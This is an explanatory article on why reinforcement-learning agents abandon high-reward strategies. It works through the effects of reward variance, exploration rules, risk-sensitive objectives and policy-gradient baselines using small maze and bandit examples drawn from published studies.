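# Why reinforcement-learning agents abandon high-reward strategies they have found: reward variance, exploration and risk attitude

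## What it means to find a strategy and abandon it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The agent acts and receives a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that actions that earned high rewards become more frequent. Researchers have used this method to play Go and video games, control robots and improve the answers of language models.

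During training, an agent sometimes finds a strategy that earns high rewards and later stops using it. This can be the right choice, even though it looks like a mistake or excessive caution from the outside. The reward record alone is often not enough to tell whether the change was right or a mistake.

### The learning loop

In a small hypothetical maze, a simulated agent has time to visit either a nearby door or a more distant vault, but not both, before the maze resets. The door always has 10 coins behind it. The vault holds 100 coins with probability p and is otherwise empty.

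An episode is one run from start to reset, and its return is the coins collected. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the field's key concepts, defines return as the cumulative reward of an episode, with or without a discount for later rewards. The difference hardly matters when each episode has a single reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation, here a left or right turn at each junction. Going to the door is a safe strategy and going to the vault is a risky one, and a policy can follow each some of the time.

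The policy generates episodes, the algorithm uses their returns to update the policy, and the updated policy generates the next episodes. The usual aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes of the same policy.

Value-based methods keep an estimate of what each action is worth. In the simplest version, each visit to the vault moves its estimate Q a fraction α of the way toward the new return R:

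Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

In longer tasks, the target also includes the estimated value of the situation the agent reaches next. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would learn nothing more about the others, so it needs some exploration. The ε-greedy rule takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one with probability ε. Boltzmann exploration makes each action's probability rise smoothly with its estimate. When two estimates are close, a very small change in them can reverse which action an ε-greedy agent usually takes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) compares the two rules for a pair of actions whose estimates change from 4.90 and 5.10 to 5.05 and 4.95. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 goes from taking the first action 5% of the time to taking it 95% of the time, while a Boltzmann agent goes only from 45% to 53%.

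Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They subtract a reference level, the baseline, from each return, then make the action more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose p is 0.15, the policy goes to the vault half the time, and the baseline is the policy's average return, 12.5. An empty vault then counts as −12.5 and a full one as +87.5. Over many visits the average is +2.5, so the probability of choosing the vault rises on average, but through frequent small decreases and rare large increases.

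Many policy-gradient methods learn on-policy, meaning only from episodes that the current policy generates. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) gives proximal policy optimization (PPO) as its example and contrasts it with off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic, which can also use episodes from older versions of the policy. An on-policy agent that uses a strategy less often therefore gets less evidence about it. If the policy visits the vault in 1% of episodes, a thousand episodes will include about ten visits, and at p = 0.15 all ten will be empty about one time in five.

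### Expected return and the lucky episode

At p = 0.05 the vault yields an average of 5 coins a visit, half of what the door pays. An agent that goes there twenty times still has a 64% chance of finding it full at least once. If that agent later goes to the door every time, it gives up nothing of value, because its expected return doubles from 5 coins to 10, even though its best episode brought 100.

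At p = 0.15 the vault averages 15, which makes it a better choice than the door, but the chance that it is empty on five visits in a row is 44% (0.85 to the fifth power). If the agent starts with the correct estimate of 15 and moves it a tenth of the way toward each new return, five empty visits lower the estimate to 8.9, below the door's 10. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 then visits the vault in 5% of episodes instead of 95%.

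In a training log, both histories can appear as a return of 100, some zeros, and then a long run of 10s. The jackpot is weak evidence of which one occurred, because a full vault is only three times as probable at p = 0.15 as at p = 0.05. Estimating the vault's average return also takes many visits. At p = 0.15, single returns have a standard deviation of about 36 coins, so it takes about 200 visits to reduce the standard error of the average to 2.5 coins, half the difference in mean return between the vault and the door.

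Some algorithms do not distinguish good actions from lucky ones. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines methods that train a network to reproduce the actions that accompanied a given return, then set a high return as its target. These methods fail on the paper's gambling task even with infinite data. In that task, one action always gives a reward of 1, and two others give random rewards with lower averages. The maze illustrates why the methods fail. Every episode that returned 100 went to the vault, so an agent with a target of 100 goes to the vault whether p is 0.15 or 0.05.

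### Four explanations for abandonment

Abandonment means a lasting fall in the probability that an agent uses a strategy it has already tried and received high reward from. The term excludes strategies the agent never found and drops in probability that further training soon reverses. It does not imply a mistake, and the agent at the 5-coin vault is right to abandon the vault.

Four explanations are possible, and more than one can apply to the same training run. The simplest is that the earlier strategy was not better on average than the later one. Researchers can check this by running a saved copy of the earlier policy for many episodes without further updates and comparing its mean return, not its best return, with the later policy's mean return.

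Another possibility is that the strategy was better but the agent drew an unlucky sample. After five empty visits to the vault, the agent switches to the door, which gives it no information about the vault. An estimate that is too low therefore tends to stay low, while one that is too high gets corrected because the agent keeps visiting (the hot stove effect). In *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?* (Vivanti, 2021), 100 value-learning agents started with the correct values for two levers, one that paid 1 on average with a standard deviation of 2.5 and one that always paid 0. All of them ended up pulling the lever that paid nothing. The set-up is close to a worst case, because exploration faded over the run and the worthless lever had no noise that could have pushed its estimate down. Still, it shows that an agent that starts with the correct values can abandon the better strategy if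 it keeps learning.

The agent may also abandon the vault because of the objective its designer chose. If that objective penalizes variance, an agent that has judged the vault correctly can still be right to choose the door at p = 0.15, accepting a lower average return in exchange for steadier ones.

Finally, the agent may lose the behaviour because of how its policy is updated or how its network stores it. Some policy-gradient updates are committal, meaning they make whatever action the agent just took more probable, even a poor one, so a run of trips to the door can make the agent less likely to go to the vault. A neural network also uses one set of weights for all of the agent's behaviour, so training on one corridor of the maze can change which way the agent turns in another. The agent may then lose the route to the vault even though the reward there has not changed.

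The right fix depends on why the agent abandoned the strategy. More exploration helps if unlucky rewards made the agent's estimate too low. It doesn't change an objective that penalises variance, and it wastes episodes if the agent was right to leave the 5-coin vault.

### Three meanings of "risk attitude"

Calling the agent that settles for the door risk-averse is ambiguous, because the label could describe the objective, the learning algorithm or the trained policy, and it can be true of one but false of the others.

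The objective's risk attitude is a matter of how the quantity being maximised treats variance. The plain mean is neutral. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) uses an objective in which a single number, β, sets the attitude:

J = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var(R)

Here E[·] denotes the average over episodes, and the approximation holds for small β. As β goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary mean. A negative β penalises variance and a positive one rewards it. In the maze, with β = −0.01, the vault at p = 0.15 scores 9.96, so the door scores slightly higher despite its lower average. With β = +0.02, the vault at p = 0.05 scores about 13.9, so the objective favours it even though choosing it loses half the coins on average. Other objectives depend only on bad outcomes, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst given fraction of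 episodes. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) contrasts CVaR, which concerns the tail of the distribution, with a variance penalty, which suppresses the overall spread.

An algorithm can have a risk attitude that is not in its objective. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) call an algorithm risk-neutral if it ends up choosing actions with the same mean reward equally often, and risk-averse if it ends up favouring the less variable one. In their example, one lever always pays 0 and another pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, so both have a mean of 0. They prove that if ε-greedy's exploration rate shrinks slowly toward zero, the probability that it chooses the sure lever approaches one. The algorithm uses only averages of past rewards and has no term for variance, so its risk aversion comes from how it collects those rewards. The aversion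 also appears for a time when the variable lever has the higher mean, which is the case relevant to abandonment.

A learned risk attitude is a preference about variance that a trained policy shows when its weights are frozen and it is given the odds. The maze can't reveal one, because a policy that goes to the door every time may have learned to avoid gambles in general or may just attach a low probability to one particular vault. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to offer the frozen policy new gambles with stated odds, vary the spread while holding the mean fixed, and see whether its choices change with the spread. So when an emergently risk-averse algorithm produces an agent that avoids the vault, the agent won't necessarily avoid other gambles.

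### Variable rewards and untested options

An agent at the vault does not know whether this visit will yield a reward, and it may not know p. The first kind of uncertainty, the inherent variability of a random event, is usually called *aleatoric*. The second, a lack of knowledge, is called *epistemic*. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that more data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates this with a biased coin. Repeated flips improve the estimate of the probability of heads, but the next flip is as random as before.

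The same distinction applies to danger. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates hazards that an agent can avoid once it understands its environment, such as an obstacle that never moves, from actions that may turn out badly however much it knows. Hazards of the first kind give the agent a reason to learn its environment. The vault is of the second kind, because no amount of learning guarantees a reward on the next visit.

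An agent can explore unfamiliar options without preferring variance. Suppose p is either 0.05 or 0.15, with even odds, and the agent has 1,000 episodes left. Averaged over both possibilities, the vault pays 10, the same as the door. An agent that cares only about the mean should still try the vault. Two hundred visits earn as much on average as 200 visits to the door, and they will nearly always show which value of p is correct. After that, the agent earns 15 an episode if the vault is good and returns to the door for 10 if it is not. The remaining 800 episodes therefore bring 12.5 each on average instead of 10, a gain of about 2,000 coins in total. Practical algorithms often approximate this reasoning with an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. Murphy notes that the bonus is large when the count of past tries is small.

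The two attitudes can also be set separately, as in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019), by choosing what a risk-sensitive utility function applies to. An agent that applies it to the return itself reacts to the variation between 0 and 100, while one that applies it to the expected return under each possible version of the environment reacts only to its uncertainty about p.

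Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024) report in *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration* that simply adding uncertainty from ignorance to uncertainty from variable payouts leads to excessive risk-taking and unstable behaviour. A bonus for ignorance about the vault fades as visits accumulate, but a bonus for the spread of its payouts persists and can keep an agent returning to a 5-coin vault long after there is nothing left to learn about it.

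## Theory: why learners that estimate values avoid variable rewards

A learner that mostly takes the option with the highest estimate corrects its overestimates but tends to keep its underestimates, as with the vault after five empty visits. Variable rewards cause larger errors in both directions, but mainly the underestimates last, so the learner tends to end up with the options whose rewards vary least.

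Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They wanted to explain why people and organisations look averse to risk and change, without assuming that they dislike either. They argue that any process that repeats what has succeeded is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and therefore against risky and novel options in particular. The bias is weaker in learners that adapt slowly, imprecisely or with an unreliable memory, but these learners also stay longer with options that really are poor.

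In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell shows formally that a learner who cares only about the mean may come to prefer a sure reward to an uncertain one with the same mean and a symmetric distribution. This can happen even if the learner follows an optimal learning policy. Testing an option means giving up reward whenever the alternative is better, so even a good learner stops testing it at some point, and some learners stop because of bad luck.

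The skew of the rewards also affects whether learners avoid a variable option. Suppose an option pays 1.2 nine times in ten and loses 0.8 otherwise, for a mean of 1. After five tries, 59% of learners have seen no loss and rate the option at 1.2, above a sure reward of 1. Denrell shows that this kind of negative skew can produce risk-seeking behaviour. He also finds that learners take more risks if they can see what the option they passed over would have paid, because they keep improving their estimate of an option they have abandoned. This finding fits experiments on people.

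### Smaller samples are enough

These arguments depend on the assumption that a learner may stop choosing an option altogether after poor rewards. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that only samples the option less. It observes a few rewards, averages them, and takes a second sample whose size depends on that average. It then averages all the rewards, weighting each equally.

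In his example, rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner observes two rewards, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The first two rewards therefore have a weight of 2/12 in the final average if they average above zero, and 2/3 if they average below it. In expectation, a first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17, and a first average of −1 shrinks to about −0.67. Across all learners, the final average has a mean of −0.141, and between 58% and 59% of learners end with an average below zero.

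Denrell's proof comes down to one relation, where u is the option's true mean, k the size of the first sample and n the size of the second:

E[final average] = u + Cov(first average, k/(k + n))

The fraction k/(k + n) is the weight of the first sample in the final average. If good first results lead to larger second samples, that weight falls as the first average rises. The covariance is then negative, so the final average is too low in expectation. This holds for any reward distribution with a finite mean and variance. In the example, the bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 5 gives −0.705. The bias disappears as the samples grow, because an average of many rewards approaches the true mean regardless of how the learner decided when to stop.

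Bayesian updating only partly solves the problem. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who start with a correct prior distribution over the option's mean and account for sample size when they update. Their beliefs are correct on average, but most of them still end below the prior mean. With the same sampling rule and a prior variance of 1, the proportion is 53.4% if the reward variance is 1 and 57.7% if it is 5. The average stays correct because the pessimists, who have little data, end closer to the prior mean than the optimists, who are fewer and have more data. If each learner acts only on its current belief, most can still turn away from the option.

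### A case worked by hand

Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The risky option has a mean reward of 1.6, so a learner that maximises expected reward should choose it every time. Suppose also that the learner starts with correct estimates for both options. Each time it takes the risky option, it moves that option's estimate halfway to the reward received. It always takes the option with the higher estimate.

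The first try pays nothing 60% of the time. The estimate then falls to 0.8 and the learner moves to the safe option, whose reward never changes, so it never comes back. If the first try pays 4, the estimate rises to 2.8, and the learner keeps choosing the risky option after one zero (1.4) but not after two in a row (0.7). Two zeros in a row are enough to make it leave even after a long run of wins, because the estimate can never reach 4 and two zeros divide it by four. Two zeros in a row are also certain to occur eventually. On average, the learner tries the risky option 2.8 times before leaving, and only about 3% of learners are still choosing it after ten tries.

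The learner loses 0.6 a round from then on, though it began with the right answer. Skew is part of the problem, because most single tries of the risky option return less than its mean. But half the learners would still abandon a symmetric gamble with the same mean and a wide enough spread after the first try.

Occasional random choices let the learner return to the risky option. With an exploration rate ε of 0.1, it takes the option that looks worse in 5% of rounds. One win is enough to bring it back, because moving halfway to 4 from any positive estimate gives more than 2. To return, the learner must try the risky option at random (probability 0.05) and win (0.4), which gives a 2% chance in each round. On average, it therefore spends 50 rounds away and then fewer than five rounds with the risky option before the next pair of zeros. Overall it chooses the better option in about 13% of rounds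 and earns 1.08 a round, not much more than the safe option pays. At ε = 0.01, the average absence lasts 500 rounds, and the learner chooses the better option in only 1.4% of rounds.

### The random walk behind ε-greedy

The learner in this example gives recent rewards a lot of weight, so a few low ones can easily make it avoid an option. Haupt and Narayanan's result, which the maze section introduced with a lever that gives a reward of +1 or −1, applies to a version of ε-greedy whose estimates are steadier because it takes a plain average of all past rewards from each option.

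The newer version of their theorem, in Haupt and Narayanan's *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (2026), has conditions on both exploration and rewards. The exploration rate must shrink to zero, so that ε-greedy eventually acts on its estimates almost all the time. The rate must also shrink slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite, so that the algorithm keeps trying every option. A rate of 1/t in round t meets both conditions. One option must give a fixed reward at least as high as the mean reward of any other option, and the others must have continuous, symmetric reward distributions. The probability that the algorithm chooses the fixed reward then approaches one, even if other options have the same mean.

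The proof sets the fixed reward to 0 and tracks a random walk X, the running total of rewards from a risky option with the same mean. X changes only when the algorithm picks the risky option. The probability of that is 1 − ε/2 when X is positive, because the risky option then has the higher average, and ε/2 when X is negative.

At ε = 0.01, X moves in almost every round while it is positive, but only about once in 200 rounds while it is negative. Its steps are equally likely to go up or down, but it spends most of its time below zero because it moves so rarely there. The imbalance grows as ε shrinks.

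Haupt and Narayanan make this precise by considering the time since X last crossed zero, which tends to grow without limit. For X to be positive a long time after its last crossing, a fair random walk must have stayed positive for almost that many steps. The probability of staying positive for n steps is about 1/√(πn), which is 5.6% for 100 steps and 0.56% for 10,000. For X to be negative after the same time, the walk need only have stayed below zero for a few steps.

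The bias also appears in simulations that relax the theorem's conditions. When every good option varies, ε-greedy still chooses the least variable one most often, though no longer nearly every time. It also strongly favours the fixed reward when the risky rewards have a skewed exponential distribution.

However, perfect risk aversion requires the options to have equal means. Haupt and Narayanan show that if the risky option is better on average, the probability of choosing a worse option goes to zero under the same exploration conditions. Given enough time, a learner that uses plain averages and keeps exploring stops avoiding the risky option.

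That can take a long time. In one simulation, a safe option gives a reward of 0, a risky one gives a random reward between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1, and a third always gives −1. After 1,000 rounds, the algorithm still chooses the safe option more than half the time. One reason is that the exploration rate of 1/t produces only about 7.5 random choices in 1,000 rounds, or 2.5 per option. The average of two or three rewards from the risky option has a standard error of about 0.4, four times that option's advantage over the safe one. If training ended at this point, the agent would appear to have permanently rejected the better option.

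### Estimates that keep forgetting

Each new reward changes a plain average less as data accumulate. Suppose the learner in the worked case counts its initial estimate of 1.6 as one observation and gives every later reward the same weight. The first zero still lowers the estimate to 0.8, so 60% of learners still leave at once. But a learner that wins its first try will stay through three zeros in a row, and each further win lets it stay through more. Without any exploration, 69% of these learners eventually leave and 31% stay with the risky option for good, whereas none stay under the halfway rule.

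Fading exploration widens the difference. With plain averages and an exploration rate ε of 1/t, learners that left the risky option still try it occasionally, and their averages for it approach 1.6. With the halfway rule, two zeros are always enough to make a learner leave, so the chance of leaving stays the same however long it has trained, while the chance of coming back shrinks with ε. The proportion of rounds in which the learner chooses the better option therefore falls toward zero, even though it tries that option infinitely often.

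Denrell proves that recency-weighted estimates are also too low in his two-sample setting if good early results lead to larger samples. If each new reward gets weight b, an early belief keeps a weight of (1 − b)ⁿ after n more rewards. With b = 0.5, half of an early mistake remains after one more reward, and about a thousandth remains after ten.

Reinforcement-learning algorithms often use recency weights because an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards, and that changes during training, so old returns can be misleading. A smaller learning rate reduces the risk of leaving by accident. From a correct estimate of 1.6, it takes five zeros in a row to go below 1 at a learning rate of 0.1, and 47 at 0.01. But Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* that very small learning rates also slow down training.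 Denrell and March describe this trade-off. If the option were worth only 0.5, an estimate that started at 1.6 would need about 79 tries to fall below 1 at a learning rate of 0.01, but only two at 0.5.

### The boring policy trap

Vivanti applies the same reasoning to Q-learning, a common value-based method, and calls the result the "boring policy trap". A boring policy has low variance and a low mean, while an interesting one has high variance and a high mean. The noise in a policy's own rewards acts as a kind of exploration because it shifts the agent's estimate of that policy and sometimes makes another policy look better. This happens often when the agent follows the interesting policy and rarely when it follows the boring one, so the trap is easier to fall into than to get out of.

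An agent that does not deliberately explore can leave the boring policy only after what Vivanti calls a complementary error, a streak of unusually low rewards that brings the boring policy's estimated value below the interesting policy's. In one run, the boring lever's rewards had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the interesting lever's had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 7. The agent switched to the boring lever at episode 40 and returned to the interesting one at episode 320. A complementary error cannot happen if the boring lever always gives the same reward.

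In that set-up, all 100 agents ended up on the lever that gave no reward, but the printed equations do not fully explain why. The update adds 0.95 times the agent's highest current estimate to each reward, as Q-learning does in tasks with many steps. If an agent kept pulling the lever with no reward, each pull would multiply that lever's estimate by 0.9975, until it fell below any positive estimate for the better lever and the agent switched back. The result is easier to understand if each pull counts as a complete episode with nothing after it. It is therefore good evidence for the trap in one-step problems, but weaker evidence for longer tasks.

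An agent can also begin training in the trap. Vivanti and colleagues note that with random initial estimates, about half of agents will rate the boring action higher in any given situation. With ten such situations and independent estimates, only about one agent in a thousand would start outside the trap in all of them. Random exploration is therefore useful for correcting the estimates of options the agent has already rejected, as well as for finding new options. The risk of starting in the trap is also a reason to explore heavily at the start of training. Clipping, which limits how far one reward can move an estimate, is less useful because it makes the trap harder to leave as well as harder to enter.

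Their remedy is to add zero-mean random noise to the less variable rewards until their spread matches the rest. When one lever gave a constant reward and the other's rewards had a standard deviation of 2.5, the added noise also had a standard deviation of 2.5, and most of the 100 agents ended up on the better lever. The noise does not change either lever's mean or give the agent new information about the lever it has left. The agent goes back because the noise sometimes makes its estimate of the boring lever too low, which can also make it leave the boring lever when that lever is better.

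Vivanti proposes a separate problem for deep networks, the "manipulative consultant". A value network learns by reducing its prediction error, and it can predict steady rewards more accurately than variable ones. Vivanti argues that training therefore pushes the network toward estimates that steer the agent to steady rewards. In the experiment, agents on the boring lever did have smaller errors, but that would be true whatever had brought them there. A standard Q-learning update fits the network to the data it has received and does not reward it for causing the agent to collect more predictable data, so the smaller errors alone are not evidence of such steering.

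### Reweighting and optimism

Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections that act on the estimates themselves. One gives more weight to rewards from choices that were unlikely when the algorithm made them. If πᵢ is the probability with which it made choice i, rᵢ is the reward and N is the number of times it has tried the option, the new estimate is

reweighted estimate = (1/N) Σ rᵢ/√πᵢ

The adjustment multiplies each reward by 1/√π, where π is the probability that the option was picked. A reward from an option with a 5% chance of being picked therefore counts about 4.5 times as much, while one from an option with a 95% chance counts only about 3% more. In the random walk, steps below zero remain rare but become larger. The expected squared movement per round is then the same on both sides of zero, because the probability π of a step cancels the factor 1/π in its squared size. The walk no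 longer spends more time below zero, and the algorithm eventually chooses the fixed and risky options equally often.

The square root matters because dividing by π itself, the usual way to remove bias from the estimate, can still leave the choices biased. In simulations, it makes the algorithm risk-seeking. The walk then moves faster below zero than above it, so it spends most of its time above zero.

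Reweighting needs much more exploration. The proof uses an exploration rate of t^(−1/2+κ), with κ between 0 and 1/2 (the minus sign is missing from the printed theorem but appears in Haupt and Narayanan's regret analysis). Their simulations use t^(−0.49), which gives about 65 random choices in the first 1,000 rounds, compared with 7.5 at a rate of 1/t. At 1/t, the algorithm favours the safe option again. The proof also covers only two options, both with a mean reward of zero and one with a fixed reward. Adding a third, clearly worse option to the simulation brought back the preference for safety.

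The other correction, optimism, adds an exploration bonus to the average reward:

optimistic estimate = average reward + ρ √(ln t/N)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. The algorithm gives an untried option an infinite estimate, so it tries every option at least once. If it then stops choosing an option, N stays fixed while ln t grows, so the bonus rises until the algorithm eventually chooses that option again. Haupt and Narayanan show that with a large enough ρ, the algorithm divides its choices equally among any number of options that share the highest mean, which makes optimism more general than reweighting.

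Suppose the risky option from the worked case has given a reward of 4 once in five tries, for an average of 0.8, and the algorithm has chosen the safe option in the other 95 of its first 100 rounds. With ρ = 2, the risky option's optimistic estimate is 2.7 and the safe option's is 1.4, so the algorithm tries the risky option again. The risky option's average is then likely to move back up toward 1.6.

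If the option really were worth only 0.8, the same bonus would make the algorithm waste roughly 35 of the first 100 rounds on it, and about 5% of the first 10,000. A smaller ρ wastes fewer rounds but also protects less against risk aversion, and at ρ = 0.02 the simulated algorithm became risk-averse again. The right ρ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were 100 times larger, ρ would have to be 100 times larger to have the same effect.

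Neither proof covers recency-weighted estimates, and the optimism bonus can fail badly with them. Under the halfway rule, an estimate is only about as precise as an average of three rewards, however many the learner has seen. Suppose that after 1,000 tries of the risky option, two zeros have lowered its estimate to 0.7. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 2, the bonus would not make up the difference of 0.3 until about round 6 billion. For the learner to return sooner, N would have to count only the recent tries that still affect the estimate.

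## Theory: how policy-gradient updates can lose the best action

The value-based learners in the previous section gave up good options because unlucky rewards had lowered the options' estimated values. A policy-gradient agent can lose its best action even when each action's reward is fixed and the update uses the exact gradient, with no sampling error.

### One exact update, step by step

A bandit is a task in which each episode consists of a single choice among a few actions, or arms. Suppose a machine has three buttons. Gold always pays 1, silver always pays 0.7 and blank always pays 0. The policy keeps a score θ for each button and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule:

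π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

The objective is the mean reward, J = Σ_b π(b) r(b). A small increase in θₐ raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers each other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on J gives the gradient:

gₐ = ∂J/∂θₐ = π(a)(r(a) − J)

An update adds η gₐ to the score of each action a, where η is the step size. This raises the score of every action whose reward exceeds the mean, but in proportion to how often the policy already takes that action.

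A higher score does not guarantee a higher probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. An action gains only if its score rises faster than the average score, weighted by probability:

rate of change of log π(a) = gₐ − Σ_b π(b) g_b

Suppose the policy presses gold 1% of the time, silver 80% and blank 19%, which makes J equal to 0.57. The next update then has these effects per unit of step size:

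| Button | Reward | Probability | Reward minus mean | Change in score | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 | 0.01 | +0.43 | +0.0043 | −0.058 |
| Silver | 0.7 | 0.80 | +0.13 | +0.104 | +0.041 |
| Blank | 0 | 0.19 | −0.57 | −0.108 | −0.171 |

Gold's score rises, but silver's rises 24 times as much, so at a step size of 1, gold's probability falls from 1% to 0.94%. The mean reward still rises, from 0.57 to 0.59, because the update moves probability from blank to silver.

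An agent that learns from sampled presses gets the same changes in score on average, but individual updates vary widely in size. Suppose it presses one button per update and uses J as its baseline. A press of gold doubles gold's probability from 1% to 2%. A press of silver instead lowers it by about 2% of its value, and a press of blank lowers it by 28% of its value, because silver takes up all the probability that blank loses and some of gold's. The agent can therefore press gold, receive the highest reward on the machine, and still press gold less and less often afterwards.

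*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any bandit with an action whose reward lies strictly between the best and the worst, there are policies from which an exact gradient update lowers the probability of the best action (Lemma 2). The proof uses a policy that gives the next-best action nearly all the probability and makes the best action so rare that the next-best action's reward is above the mean.

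The lemma holds at any step size, so smaller steps only slow the decline. But it requires the intermediate reward. If every reward is 0 or 1, exact updates always raise the total probability of the actions with reward 1, though a rare action among them can still lose probability to a common one. This can happen when a language model has several ways of reaching a correct answer.

### Recovery, and runs that end too soon

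With exact gradients, gold's probability eventually recovers. At a step size of 1, it reaches a low of just under 0.2% after about 500 updates. By then blank is even rarer than gold, so the mean reward is close to 0.7 and silver's advantage over the mean has almost disappeared, while gold's is still about 0.3. Gold's probability is back at 1% after about 1,800 updates and passes 50% after about 2,000.

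Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, give the general guarantee for a bandit with one best action. At a step size of 2/5, the gap between the best reward and the policy's mean reward after t updates is at most

5 / (c² t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has. With exact gradients, c is always above zero. If all K actions start out equally probable, c is at least 1/K, so gold's long decline requires a policy that already favours another button.

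The guarantee can still be of little practical use, because learning takes a long time when c is small. Mei and colleagues note that c can shrink exponentially as the number of situations in a task grows.

The exact gradient raises gold's score at every update, even if the agent hasn't pressed gold recently. When the agent learns from samples, about 99% of that average increase comes from the 1% of updates in which it presses gold. If an agent pressed one button per update, with probabilities that followed the exact path above, it would have a better than one-in-four chance of never pressing gold in its first 500 updates. A real run without gold presses would do worse, because gold's probability would drop below that path. If training stopped there, the policy would appear from the log to have converged on silver, with no sign that it could recover.

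Jiang and colleagues show a similar outcome in a bandit with 100 arms and fixed rewards. They started the policy with a sharp peak on an arm worth 0.6, when another arm was worth 1. Ordinary policy-gradient training quickly settled at 0.6 and stayed there, while a sufficiently risk-seeking objective reached 1.

### Committal updates

A low baseline can make the problem much worse. If the baseline is below every reward, each update makes the sampled action more probable, even if that action is the worst one.

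Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, study these updates mainly with the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a softmax policy in a bandit, it adds

η (R − b) / π(a)

to the score of the sampled action and leaves the other scores alone, where R is the reward and b the baseline. Without sampling error, this method works very well. Each exact update adds η r(a) to every score, so at a step size of 1 gold's score gains 0.3 on silver's every time. Gold becomes the most probable button after 15 updates instead of about 2,000.

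Sampling can make a policy-gradient agent lose the best action. In the simplest test, one arm always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and the baseline is −1. A pull of the worse arm therefore counts as +1 and makes that arm more probable. With a step size of 0.5 and even odds at the start, consecutive pulls of the worse arm raise its probability from 50% to 73%, 84%, 91% and 94%. The probability rises so fast that the agent has about a 24% chance of never pulling the better arm.

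Chung and colleagues ran 100 agents for 200 updates at each of three step sizes. As the step size grew, the share that settled on the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% and then 22%. Agents with larger steps also settled sooner. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented these failures, because every update would then have made the better arm more likely, whichever arm the agent pulled.

These figures are based on where the runs ended, so they may include agents that never pulled the better arm. Such agents did not abandon the better strategy because they never found it, so the percentages are an upper limit on abandonment in this test. The natural gradient also makes a large update after a rare success. If an action has a probability of 1%, a reward 0.5 above the baseline adds 1.25 to its score at a step size of 0.025, which more than triples its odds. An agent that has just sampled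 the best action is therefore less likely to lose it than one that has not.

#### Equal variance, opposite outcomes

Researchers usually justify baselines as a way to reduce the variance of the sampled gradient. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the average update unchanged, so the best baseline would seem to be the one with the least variance. Chung and colleagues tested this idea on a bandit with the same rewards as the gold, silver and blank buttons. They compared two baselines, one 0.5 above the minimum-variance baseline and one 0.5 below it. Both give the same variance because the variance is quadratic in the baseline.

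The agents started with probabilities of about 0.6% for gold, 12% for silver and 88% for blank. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on silver. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached gold, though sometimes more slowly. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled on silver. With the policy's own mean reward as the baseline, a common choice, every run reached gold but took longer. A repeat with 40 runs per baseline gave the same pattern. Failures were less common when the starting policy was less lopsided, and small step sizes also weakened the effect.

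Theorem 1 in the same paper confirms that, on this bandit, the natural gradient with the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of converging to a worse arm. With any baseline between 0.7 and 1, the updates have more variance but converge to gold with probability one. Pressing gold then raises its probability directly, and pressing silver or blank raises it indirectly by lowering the probability of the button pressed.

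The minimum-variance baseline can fail because it is an average of the rewards that gives the most weight to the actions with the largest updates, which under the natural gradient are the rare ones. When blank is rare, its reward of 0 can lower the baseline below silver's reward of 0.7, and every press of silver then makes silver more probable.

#### Longer tasks and other ways of sampling

Chung and colleagues also tested agents in a small simulated world of four rooms. The farthest room held a goal worth 1, and two nearer rooms held goals worth 0.6 and 0.3. With the natural gradient, lower baselines made the policy less random sooner and often left the agent with a poor route. With the lowest baseline, agents got stuck on policies that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines gave higher returns, though the agents did not fully converge to the best route.

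The results in the same rooms were less clear with the plain gradient. Raising or lowering the baseline by a fixed amount made little difference. When the researchers scaled the change to the size of the updates, the higher baseline kept the policy more random but reduced its returns. Low baselines therefore do not cause premature commitment in every algorithm.

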